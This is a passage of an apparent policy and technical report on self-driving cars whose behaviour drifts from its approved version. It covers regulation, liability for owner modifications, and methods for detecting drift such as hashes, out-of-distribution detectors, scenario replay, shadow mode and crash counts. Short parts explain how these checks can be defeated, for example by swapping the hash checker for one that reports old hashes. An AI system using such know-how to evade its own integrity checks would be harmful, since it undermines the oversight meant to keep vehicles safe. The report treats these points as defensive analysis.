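One UN document appears to rule out Case C, in which a car learns its owner's driveway. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems covered by vehicle regulations do not learn through "incremental training in the field". A retrained system counts as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as an update under Regulation 156.

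The catalogue lists this document without a number or date. It is probably a version of the reference document on artificial intelligence that an expert group is drafting for the UN vehicle forum. The August 2026 draft, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises, covers the same subject and lists very similar uses, from perception and planning to monitoring vehicle parts.

That document is not law. According to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), the group had not finished it by June 2026 and now plans to submit a formal version in June 2027. Such informal groups can only develop proposals for the forum to consider. The sentence about learning is therefore best read as a description of current practice and of what the experts expect from manufacturers. A company whose cars adjusted their own model weights overnight would not break any rule by contradicting that sentence,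 but it would still have to comply with Regulation 156 and the rules under which its cars were approved.

It seems broadly right as a description. Waymo used fleet-wide software releases to change how its cars handled school buses and construction zones, and no car appears to have retrained itself. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, another UN body, told the 2022 meeting that manufacturers would need to freeze and test AI software before deploying it.

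A car whose weights never change can still store a map or receive a message from its operator. Freezing the network also doesn't stop the roads from changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a catalogue of 23 AI risks that the same group compiled in April 2026. The catalogue includes distribution shift, in which the data a model meets differ from its training data, and concept drift, in which the right response to the same input changes. Both can make frozen software less safe. The group's draft from that month also noted that current rules may need to be reviewed to cover how AI is tested and updated.

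### Change after approval in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for approving automated driving systems. The rules cover fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. The manufacturer must ensure that the vehicle stays free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, and must have a process for keeping the system compliant as sensors wear out and new traffic scenarios appear. Software updates have to follow Regulation 156, and the system has its own version of the RXSWIN.

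Under these rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle can therefore drift far from its approved behaviour and still meet the standard. Suppose human drivers have four serious failures per million trips and the approved version has one. If retraining raises the vehicle's figure to two, its failure rate is double that of the approved version but still half that of human drivers.

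The car must record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, stops after a failure, and requests to remote operators. It does not have to record ordinary driving in the same way. For example, it must keep the start of a lane change only if an event such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an aborted lane change follows within 30 seconds. If an update shortened the gap to the vehicle ahead from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds, the required record might show nothing unusual until a car had to brake hard.

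For each event, the car must also record which software was running, either as the actual versions or as the identification number that covers them. The choice matters when two networks share an identification number. Suppose the old network makes an emergency manoeuvre on 2 of every 10,000 trips and the retrained one on 6. As more cars receive the update, the combined rate climbs from 2 towards 6, and an analyst who sees only one identification number may attribute the rise to something else, such as winter weather. Recording the actual versions would reveal the difference between the networks, although the analyst would still have to check that both were used in similar conditions.

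The EU rules distinguish between in-service monitoring, in which the manufacturer gathers evidence from its own data and other sources, and in-service reporting, in which it supplies data to demonstrate safety. Monitoring may therefore reveal warning signs that never appear in the manufacturer's reports to the authority. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the UN requirements on safety management and in-service reporting.

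In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU's own rules. It adds detailed requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, so that manufacturers can eventually sell them in unlimited numbers. The existing small-series scheme limits each fully automated vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year.

The operating manual for these parking systems must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. If a car park adds a steep ramp, someone has to consider whether the system can handle it before the cars use it. This is one of the few rules that address changes in the situations a vehicle encounters. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the parking requirements, even if another company operates the system.

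### The United Kingdom and the United States

The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains Regulation 156 to manufacturers in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second permission, under which the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving. A company called the authorised self-driving entity then has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the Act's self-driving test. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

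This approach could cover changes that leave the software version the same, because the company's duty concerns how the vehicle drives. Much depends on detailed regulations made under the Act. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The US federal government does not approve self-driving vehicles, so there is no federal approval that a software update could affect. The manufacturer decides whether its new software is ready, and NHTSA can investigate if a defect appears. When Waymo released the software that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses, federal regulators scrutinized it only after cars had done so on public roads. States can act too, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

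The American vote for Global Technical Regulation 26 has not changed this. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on new guidance for automated driving systems. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, continuous monitoring and improvements after deployment, but it would be voluntary. A manufacturer could follow it closely and still send out a retrained network without asking a federal official first.

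### The four cases

The table applies Regulation 156 to Cases A to D. Case B has two rows, because the result depends on the manufacturer's own assessment.

| Case | New software version? | Must the RXSWIN change? | Who examines the change before it reaches the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged software meets snow | No | No | Nobody, since there is no update |
| B: retrained software that leads to an extension | Yes | Yes | The manufacturer, then the authority |
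| B: retrained software that the manufacturer judges covered | Yes | No | The manufacturer |
| C: a car stores its owner's driveway | Probably not | No | Nobody examines the stored data |
| D: the owner selects an existing profile | No | No | The authority, if the original evidence covered the profile |

In Case A, other duties have to fill the gap. Under the EU rules, the system must recognise conditions such as snow and stop safely if they lie outside its operational design domain. If the domain includes snow, the process for new traffic scenarios should lead the manufacturer to gather evidence, but neither duty guarantees that the manufacturer will do so before the first snowfall.

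Whether Case C counts as a software update depends on the wording of Regulation 156. The regulation counts digital data as software, so a stored map of the driveway could qualify. But it defines a software update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version, and the car has received no package. The rule on changing the RXSWIN applies to software "modified by the vehicle manufacturer", while here the car modified its own data. On a literal reading, neither the map nor altered network weights trigger the procedure for updates. An authority might read the wording more broadly, especially if the car had altered its network's weights.

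The authority may have approved the learning function along with the rest of the car. If so, learning a driveway adds no new function, and the manufacturer has nothing to declare. The reliability of the approval would then depend on the evidence about everything the car might learn.

In Case D, an owner who switches to a profile already in the car has not installed an update. If the manufacturer later adds a faster profile, or unlocks one that was switched off at approval, it has to assess the change as an update. The same applies if it changes a profile's parameters but keeps the name, because the definition of an update includes configuration parameters.

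The EU rules also limit what a profile may do. The car must not put the lives of people inside above those of people outside, which would rule out the egoistic setting on Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob. The rules set no minimum following gap for ordinary traffic and require only "appropriate distances", so a manufacturer could offer a profile that follows more closely if it could show that the gap was still appropriate. If the owner instead installs somebody else's software, as in Case E, the question is who is responsible for it.

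An operator can also change a car's behaviour by sending it information, as Waymo began to do with information about regional power cuts. A new map sent as a package may count as a software update, but a live message about a power cut probably does not. The message would leave the software version unchanged, even if a car that used to wait at a junction with failed traffic lights now drove on.

Under the EU rules, the car must record a request to a remote operator and the operator's input, but the events it must record do not include a message to the whole fleet. In October 2026 the UK suggested that the UN's experts first agree on the different kinds of remote support, then consider requirements for how a car should behave when expected help does not arrive.

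## Who answers when the owner changes the vehicle

If an owner changes how a car drives, the car may lose its permission to use the road. The owner may also commit an offence, and may have to compensate anyone the car injures. The law treats these consequences separately. In Germany, a car can lose its permit because of new driving software before it has hurt anyone. In the United States, an owner can install the same software without breaking any federal rule and still owe damages after a crash.

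### When a German car loses its permit

Under section 19 of Germany's vehicle licensing regulations, the StVZO, a car's operating permit lapses if somebody changes the car in a way that alters its vehicle type, worsens its exhaust emissions or noise, or is likely to endanger road users. *Fragen zur Auslegung des § 19 StVZO* (2018), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the permit lapses without any official decision. The owner may then drive the car only on trips needed to get a new permit. The car stays registered for the time being, but the authority can set a deadline for repairs and, as a last resort, ban it from the road.

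Only the altered car loses its permit. Otherwise, as the research service points out, one owner could ground every car of the same type.

A software change can count as a change to the vehicle, because the rule doesn't require anyone to add or remove a physical part. But the change has to be deliberate, which excludes wear and accidental damage. An owner who teaches the car to handle a steep driveway has changed it deliberately. It is less clear whether the rule covers a car that gradually adapts to its owner's habits, since the owner may never have meant to alter anything.

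In January 2026 Munich's administrative court held in *Außerbetriebsetzung eines Kfz* (VG München, 2026) that there must be some degree of probability of danger, not a mere possibility. A BMW owner had fitted a different bonnet and boot lid without proof that they were permitted. The court found the danger probable enough because the new bonnet could change the airflow and come off at speed.

The owner had since obtained a favourable inspection report, but the court held that this did not revive the permit, so he had to apply for a new one. The local authority had also told him that refitting the old parts would not revive the old permit. If the same applies to software, an owner who installs an outside driving program and deletes it a week later still needs a new permit.

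The probability test is harder to apply to a driving policy than to a bonnet. The earlier wet-motorway example shows that software that shortens the following gap from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds can cause a crash. To show that danger is likely, an authority would also need to know how often such situations arise and how the software handles them.

### Workshops and owners in the United States

The closest American rule is the "make inoperative" provision, section 30122 of title 49 of the United States Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023). It forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling any part of a device installed in a vehicle to meet a federal safety standard, unless they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle in that state except for testing during repairs.

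Owners are not on that list. In a 2002 letter to the company Adaptive Mobility, NHTSA confirmed that the prohibition does not apply to people who modify their own vehicles, though it advised them to check state law first. It does apply to a business that customises cars for payment, even when the business follows the owner's instructions.

The provision also protects only equipment that a federal standard requires. Those standards cover brakes and electronic stability control, for example, but none sets a minimum following gap for an ADS. A workshop may therefore be able to install more aggressive driving software without breaking any federal rule, as long as it doesn't disable something like stability control to make the software work.

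An outside developer's position is less certain. A company that makes vehicle equipment can count as a manufacturer, but if the owner downloads and installs its software, the developer can argue that the owner did the disabling.

### Owners, users and companies in Britain

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to control the car who is not controlling it. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, and the authorised company answers to the regulator for the driving. The user still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

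The immunity of the person in the driving seat depends on the vehicle's authorisation. If an owner replaces the authorised software, the law could treat that person as an ordinary driver, with no immunity if the car runs a red light.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with injuries. If an insured car causes a crash while lawfully driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. If the policy forbids software alterations and the owner makes one that directly causes a crash, the insurer can refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries. The insurer must still compensate an injured pedestrian, but it can recover that money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

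### Paying for an injury in the European Union

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three legal routes to compensation. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must prove that somebody was careless or meant to cause harm. Under strict liability, they need only show that the harm came from a risk for which the other party is responsible. Under product liability, they must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless.

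After a car crash, strict liability and insurance often apply first. Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Fernández Llorca and colleagues left cars out of their case studies because motor insurance covers them, but they expect that a user or operator who has to pay under strict liability will often try to recover the money from the maker. A car insurer has the same incentive, so the dispute over who changed the car may begin only after the victim has been paid.

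New product liability rules will affect that dispute. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider how any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

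Suppose a car goes on sale in 2027, learns from its owner for two years and then hits a cyclist. Traditionally, the manufacturer could argue in its defence that the defect did not exist when the car was sold. The directive removes that defence if the defect lies in software the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has control if it can still send updates or if it authorised someone else's change. Manufacturers of most connected cars would meet the first condition, though a manufacturer might argue that it controls the learning program and not what one owner taught it.

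A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially can also become liable as a manufacturer. Where safety law has no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

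A dealer who installs third-party driving software and sells the car could count as its manufacturer in law. A private owner who installs the same software and drives the car would not, because they are not supplying it commercially. An injured person could still sue the owner for carelessness or rely on national rules about vehicle keepers.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

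Older cars remain under the previous directive, from 1985. However, the preamble treats a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning as a new release of the product on the day of the change. A car sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 substantially modified it.

### Proving that the change caused the crash

An injured person who blames a particular change has to show which version of the software was driving, how it differed from the approved version, and that the crash would not have happened without that difference. A claim against the manufacturer does not always require all this, because a car can be defective without having been changed. A car that no longer behaves as approved may also still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. But these facts matter when the manufacturer, the owner and an outside developer blame one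 another.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary cleaning robot that hits a baby stroller parked in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner. In one version, a recent update meant to reduce false alarms had raised the confidence the robot needed to treat something as an obstacle, which made it dismiss the stroller.

An expert with access to the robot's logs might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. This would show that detection failed, but not why. An end-to-end system may not produce such a list. The stroller might also have rolled into the robot because nobody had set the stroller's brake. The defendant could also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

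The logs are often available only to the manufacturer. Even with the logs, a court may not be able to tell which network was driving if several versions share one identification number. In a car that learns, even the exact version number isn't enough, because two cars with the same software may have learned different things. If the car overwrites its learned data every night, it may erase the state that caused the crash.

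If both the approved and the changed software have been kept, an expert can rerun the crash in simulation with each version. Suppose the changed version crashes in 50 of 100 matched runs and the approved version in 20. Even if all 20 are among the 50, the approved version still avoids 30 of the changed version's 50 crashes, or 60%. If the simulation is realistic, this supports a finding that the change probably caused the real crash. If the approved version crashes in 30 runs, it is certain to avoid only 20 of the 50, or 40%, and the court would need other evidence.

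Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims. The options they discuss include reversing the burden, so that the defendant has to disprove the claim, and rebuttable presumptions, which let a court assume a fact until the defendant disproves it.

The new directive generally leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it with presumptions. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

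These rules would help a cyclist who can show that a learning feature probably made a car dangerous but cannot explain the network's weights. An insurer can take over the cyclist's claim, but the rules may help it less, because an insurer with its own engineers may struggle to convince a court that proof is excessively difficult.

They do not help someone suing a private owner for teaching a car badly, because that claim is based on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have added disclosure duties and a presumption of causation to such claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. National rules on proving fault therefore still apply.

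A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that an expert group set up by the Commission wanted to remove this defence for products that could be expected to behave unpredictably, such as those that learn. The directive keeps the defence but lets member states exclude it under certain conditions.

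### Three kinds of owner change

The table applies these rules to the cases in which an owner influences how the car drives.

| Case | German operating permit | US "make inoperative" rule | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the car learns a driveway through a built-in feature | Probably continues, unless what it learned makes danger likely | Does not cover the owner | The manufacturer, if the learned behaviour makes the car defective |
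| D: the owner selects a permitted profile | Continues, since nobody has altered the car | Does not cover the owner | The manufacturer, if the profile makes the car defective |
| E: the owner installs outside software | Lapses if danger is likely | Does not cover the owner, but may cover a workshop | A commercial developer for its software, and the original manufacturer for its own defects |

In Case D, the owner has a good defence because the manufacturer offered the setting. If the fast profile is safe only on dry roads, the manufacturer could have made the car switch it off in rain. But with a driver-assistance system, the human must supervise the car and may be at fault for letting it drive too fast, whichever profile is on.

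In Case E, an injured person may have no viable product liability claim against anyone. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a driving program and a private owner installs it, neither is likely to count as a manufacturer. The original carmaker is liable only if its own product was also defective, for example because it let any program access the steering controls. In practice, the victim would depend on the owner's insurance.

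### Who should answer for what a car learns?

Case C is the most disputed, because the owner teaches the car through a learning feature that the manufacturer supplies. The argument for holding the manufacturer responsible is that it can limit what the car learns and test those limits, while the owner cannot inspect a neural network. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that American product liability law often considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. One such design is a car that cannot learn a following gap below 1.5 seconds.

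Suppose adding that limit to 100,000 cars costs €1 million, or €10 per car, and prevents ten crashes costing €500,000 each. The limit saves €50 per car in crash costs. A manufacturer that has to pay for the crashes will add it. If only the owners pay for them, the manufacturer has less reason to add the limit, and no owner can build it alone.

Manufacturers can reply that owners decide what to teach their cars. One owner might teach a car to wait for pedestrians, while another teaches the same model to squeeze past them. If the manufacturer pays for any harm in both cases, the second owner has less reason to be careful, and the first helps cover the expense through a higher purchase price. Some manufacturers might stop letting owners teach their cars.

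The reply is convincing when an owner deliberately defeats a safeguard, for instance by feeding the car false recordings. It is much weaker for ordinary bad driving, because any manufacturer that builds a car to imitate its owner can foresee that some owners speed and follow too closely. Di and colleagues distinguish tasks such as stopping at a stop sign, where engineers can specify the right behaviour in advance, from tasks such as merging, where it is easier to judge the result than to specify the behaviour. A manufacturer has little excuse for letting an owner's habits change how the car performs the first kind of task, but may not be able to write a complete rule for the second.

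The directive allows a compromise, because a manufacturer may be able to recover part of what it pays a victim. Suppose a defective learning feature and a reckless owner together cause €100,000 of injury to a pedestrian, and a court considers the owner 40% to blame. The pedestrian can claim the full sum from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover €40,000 from the owner under national law. If the owner is injured instead, the court can reduce the award to €60,000.

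## How drift could be detected

After a crash, an expert can rerun the scene with the approved software and with the current software to see whether a change affected the outcome. To find a change before it hurts anyone, a manufacturer or an authority could check the files in the car, watch for unfamiliar input, replay a fixed set of scenarios, run the approved version alongside the current one, or count crashes and near-misses. These methods observe different things, so some of them can miss even a large drift from the approved behaviour.

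### Checking the files

A modern cryptographic hash is a checksum that is very hard to forge, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The manufacturer can record the hashes of the approved files and sign the list with a secret key. Each car then recalculates the hashes of its files when it starts and compares them with the list.

If everything in the car matches the approved list, the car contains the approved policy. No other method can rule out drift so firmly, but the list must cover everything that affects the choice of manoeuvre, including settings, maps and stored memory. Otherwise a car set to an untested driving profile would pass. The check does not cover information that arrives during a trip, such as a remote worker's answer.

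A mismatched hash, like a mismatched checksum in a manufacturer's update register, shows only that something changed. If a car stores new data on every trip, its hash changes every time, whether the car has learned the layout of a driveway or learned to tailgate. The manufacturer can keep the learned data in a separate file so that the hash of the remaining software still matches, but 10,000 learning cars will then produce 10,000 different files to test. Marko and colleagues expected that even without learning, hardware changes and updates would leave fleets with many variants, and that manufacturers would test the rarer ones only virtually.

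An owner who replaces the driving software might also replace the program that calculates the hashes with one that reports the old hashes. A separate security chip that the owner can't reprogram makes this harder.

### Watching for unfamiliar input

*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector called ODIN with networks that choose between labels such as "slow down" and "stop". ODIN first divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature, which makes its confidence less extreme. For example, raw scores of 10 and 5 normally give 99% confidence in the first label, but only 62% at a temperature of 10. ODIN then alters the image very slightly in the direction that raises this confidence, which helps to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If the confidence is then below a threshold, ODIN flags the image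 as unfamiliar.

Other detectors compare whole collections of images. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist measured statistical distances between a network's training and test images. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The network recognised 23 kinds of road object with an average accuracy of 91%, and its accuracy was related to the distances. Road barriers, which vary a lot in appearance, had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and their distances also stood out.

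However, the test images came from the same public collection as the training images, so the experiment did not include real change over time. The method was also too slow to run while driving, and Bergler and colleagues had not yet worked out how large a distance should trigger an alarm.

Neither detector compares the current policy with the approved one. If a manufacturer retrains a car and sends it down the same dry street, the images are as familiar as before, so neither detector raises an alarm. ODIN also relies on the driving network's own confidence, so a network retrained on snow may stop triggering alarms in snow even though nobody has checked how it drives there.

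### Replaying fixed scenarios

A fixed set of scenarios tests the policy directly. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) / (all cases tested)

The planner PlanTF lost 19 of 56 scenarios (34%) after full fine-tuning. Some failures were not visible in its final result. In the *ContinualDrive* benchmark, each of the 32 scenarios it had originally passed failed after at least one of the seven updates, so the manufacturer would need to replay the whole set after every update.

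Replaying only the scenarios that were difficult for the old version would take less computing, but a manufacturer shouldn't assume that the easy ones are safe from an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of language models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which correct answers became wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes how, in image recognition, fitting new categories into a network slightly shifts the boundaries between the old ones, which can change even a confident correct answer. Driving networks may behave differently from the models in these studies.

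If a manufacturer draws 1,000 scenarios at random from real driving and finds no negative flips, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. The result doesn't apply to scenes that the set doesn't represent, such as one owner's driveway. It is also much less useful if engineers train the network on the same scenarios, because the network can then pass them without driving better anywhere else. An assessor can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret.

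Replay works well for cars that have each learned something different. Running 1,000 scenarios of 20 seconds each on copies of 10,000 personal policies takes about 55,600 hours of simulated driving, which 1,000 simulators running at normal speed can finish in less than two and a half days.

### Running both versions side by side

Engineers often test new software in shadow mode. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the new policy records what it would have done while the old one stays in control. To look for drift, a manufacturer can reverse the roles: the current version drives, and the archived approved version records what it would have done. Both receive the same sensor data, so different roads or weather cannot explain differences between their outputs.

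Only one version can control the brakes, though. For this reason, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on robot upgrades, has the passive version act in a parallel simulator. In a car without such a simulator, the approved version never affects what happens next. Suppose it would keep a gap of 2.0 seconds but the current version keeps 1.4. The car would stay close, so the approved version would keep choosing to slow down. This one difference could produce thousands of disagreements on a single motorway trip.

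An alarm rule has to distinguish a lasting change from a stray disagreement. Davalas and colleagues use one that compares a model with a human driver, and it would work for two versions of software as well. Let X_t be 1 if the two disagree at step *t* and 0 if they agree. The rule keeps a running average that gives recent steps more weight:

Z_t = (1 − λ) Z_{t−1} + λX_t

Suppose the two versions normally disagree on 2% of steps, λ is 0.05, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above normal, or about 0.087. One disagreement raises *Z* from 0.02 to 0.069, which is below the threshold. A second disagreement on the next step raises it to 0.116 and sets off the alarm.

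Running two driving networks at once takes a lot of computing power, so the manufacturer can instead record the sensor data and run the approved version later in a data centre, which *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes as an offline kind of shadow mode. Either way, the comparison covers only scenes that the car has met, so one made in summer will not reveal a change in how the car drives on snow.

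Shadow mode can also cause drift if developers use its results to retrain the software. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes training on disagreements between the software and a human driver, either in the cloud or in the vehicle itself.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Two versions seldom choose the same path, so the manufacturer needs a measure of how different their behaviour is. Comparing averages is not enough, because different behaviour can produce the same average. For example, the approved version might always leave a gap of 2.0 seconds, while the current one leaves 1.5 seconds half the time and 2.5 seconds the other half.

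Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a distance between two samples that can detect this. It starts with a function k(x, y), called a kernel, that measures how similar two observations are. *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (2024), which applies MMD to whole trajectories, gives the formula

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here *x* and *x′* are independent observations of the approved version, *y* and *y′* are independent observations of the current one, and E is the average. The formula adds the similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the similarity between them. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel and MMD is zero.

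For the following gaps, take k(x, y) = exp(−2(x − y)²). Two equal gaps have a similarity of 1, gaps half a second apart have 0.607, and gaps a full second apart have 0.135. The approved version always leaves the same gap, so the first term is 1. The average similarity between the versions is 0.607. Two observations of the current version are equal half the time and a second apart the other half, which gives an average of 0.568. So

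MMD² = 1 − 2(0.607) + 0.568 ≈ 0.35

*Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) explains the equivalent definition that gives maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) its name. MMD is the largest difference between the two samples' averages for any function in a chosen family. The paper compares policies by the actions they choose in the same sampled situations, which is also the right way to compare them when checking for drift.

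Two samples can differ a little by chance, even when they come from the same policy. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) shows how to allow for this. The analyst mixes the two samples, repeatedly draws new pairs of samples from the mixture and calculates the distance between them each time. If few of these distances are as large as the one between the original samples, the two policies probably differ.

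MMD can also measure how one driver's behaviour changes over time. *Characterizing Within-Driver Variability in Driving Dynamics During Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers* (2022) compared each of eight early manoeuvres with the same person's last four. Three of the six participants moved steadily towards their final style, two varied without a trend, and one moved closer and then away again. *EVE* (2025) uses MMD to compare a robot's short-term plan with its revised plan moments later, since a large difference may mean the robot is behaving erratically. This test doesn't need an archived version of the policy, but it wouldn't detect a policy that had drifted into consistent tailgating.

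The distance measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether it has become more dangerous. With the kernel above, shortening a gap from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds gives exactly the same MMD as lengthening it from 2.0 to 2.6. The distance also depends on the kernel. If the kernel treats gaps of 1.4 and 2.0 seconds as nearly identical, the MMD will be very small for either change.

### Matching the conditions

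A difference between the records of two versions that drove at different times means little until an analyst adjusts for driving conditions. Suppose the approved version made 10% of its trips in snow and 90% in town, while the current version makes 30% in snow and 70% in town. The approved version braked hard on 5% of snow trips and 1% of town trips, or 1.4% overall. To match the current conditions, an analyst can count each of the approved version's snow trips three times (30/10) and each of its town trips 0.78 times (70/90), which gives an adjusted rate of 2.2%. If the current version also brakes hard on 2.2% of trips, the rise from 1.4% is no evidence of drift.

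The analyst must also match the kind of road and the surrounding traffic, and with enough categories, most will contain no trips. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use a neural network to summarise each recorded scenario as a list of numbers. They then train a classifier to predict which of two sets of road tests a scenario came from. If its predictions are right with probability *a*, the mixes of scenarios in the two sets differ by at least a share 2(a − ½). In a test on artificial data, the classifier was right 49.9% of the time when the mixes were the same and 64.9% when they were very different, which implies a difference of at least about 30% in the second case.

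For a moderate mismatch, their method finds the groups of scenarios responsible and reweights only those. For a very large one, it only reports the mismatch. Reweighting cannot replace missing data, because if the approved version never drove in snow, there are no snow trips to count three times. If it made only ten snow trips, those ten would determine almost a third of the adjusted result. Lu and colleagues show that reweighting reduces the overall error only when the bias it removes is larger than the noise it adds.

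Matching can also hide drift. The network's summaries include the test car's own motion, and the mathematics holds only if the same policy drove the car in both sets. If a retrained car follows more closely, its recordings will contain shorter gaps. An analyst who matches the recordings by gap would treat this as a difference in traffic and remove the evidence of drift. It is safer to match only conditions that the car does not control, such as weather and road layout.

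### Counting crashes and near-misses

Counting crashes requires no access to the software, but serious crashes are rare. If events occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per million miles, this chance must be 5% at that rate:

e^(−n/1,000,000) = 0.05, so n = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 million miles

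One car driving 12,000 miles a year would need 250 years to cover 3 million miles, while a fleet of 10,000 identical cars would need about nine days. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, the same fleet would need to drive 300 million miles, which would take two and a half years. In *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) conclude that driving hours alone cannot feasibly prove a vehicle safe before approval.

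The three million miles must also be free of events. A car with a true rate of one event per million miles has a 5% chance of driving that far without one, and even a car ten times safer has only a 74% chance.

Detecting a change takes more driving. Over 10 million miles, a fleet with one event per million miles should average ten events. If the manufacturer investigates whenever it counts 16 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and will catch a doubled rate about 84% of the time. The fleet of 10,000 cars covers 10 million miles in a month, so this test is practical for an update that went to every car.

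Pooling miles across a fleet fails when each car has learned from its owner, because a low fleet average can hide one dangerous car, as in the earlier example of 50 personalised cars. To pool the miles, the manufacturer needs independent evidence that the cars behave alike in ways that affect safety, such as evidence that learning cannot change emergency braking.

A change that affects part of the fleet is almost as hard to see. If 1% of the cars double their event rate, the fleet average rises by only 1%:

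0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01

Detecting such a small rise with similar reliability would take roughly 60,000 events, or more than 500 years of driving by the whole fleet. Even if the manufacturer knew which 100 cars to examine, and those cars all had the same change, detection would take more than eight years.

Near-misses are more common than crashes. If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, 10,000 miles are enough for the test described above, and one car drives that far in less than a year. But the count is useful only if near-misses and crashes rise together, and a car that has stopped reacting to pedestrians may brake hard less often even though it is more likely to hit someone.

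### Monitors that keep learning

A fixed monitor becomes outdated as roads and weather change, so researchers have tried retraining it during use. An early example is Stocco and Tonella's *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, which used a simple simulator with three tracks and no other traffic. A neural network kept the simulated car on the road at up to 30 mph.

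The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It had been trained only on sunny images, so it made larger errors when rebuilding unfamiliar scenes, and a large error triggered a warning. But it also gave many warnings in sunshine, because some ordinary scenes were rare in its training data.

Stocco and Tonella therefore checked whether the car was still driving properly when a warning came. One check measured its distance from the centre of the road. The other ran the driving network 128 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the steering varied. If the car seemed to be driving well, they treated the warning as a probable false alarm and retrained the monitor, but not the driving network, giving more weight to images the monitor had rebuilt badly.

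In the set-up they judged best, probable false alarms in sunshine fell from an average of 149 per track to 11 with the steering check, and to 3 with the position check. They then made the car drive in increasingly heavy rain until it failed. When predicting three seconds ahead, the retrained monitor detected 91% of the sequences that led to a failure, compared with 73% before retraining.

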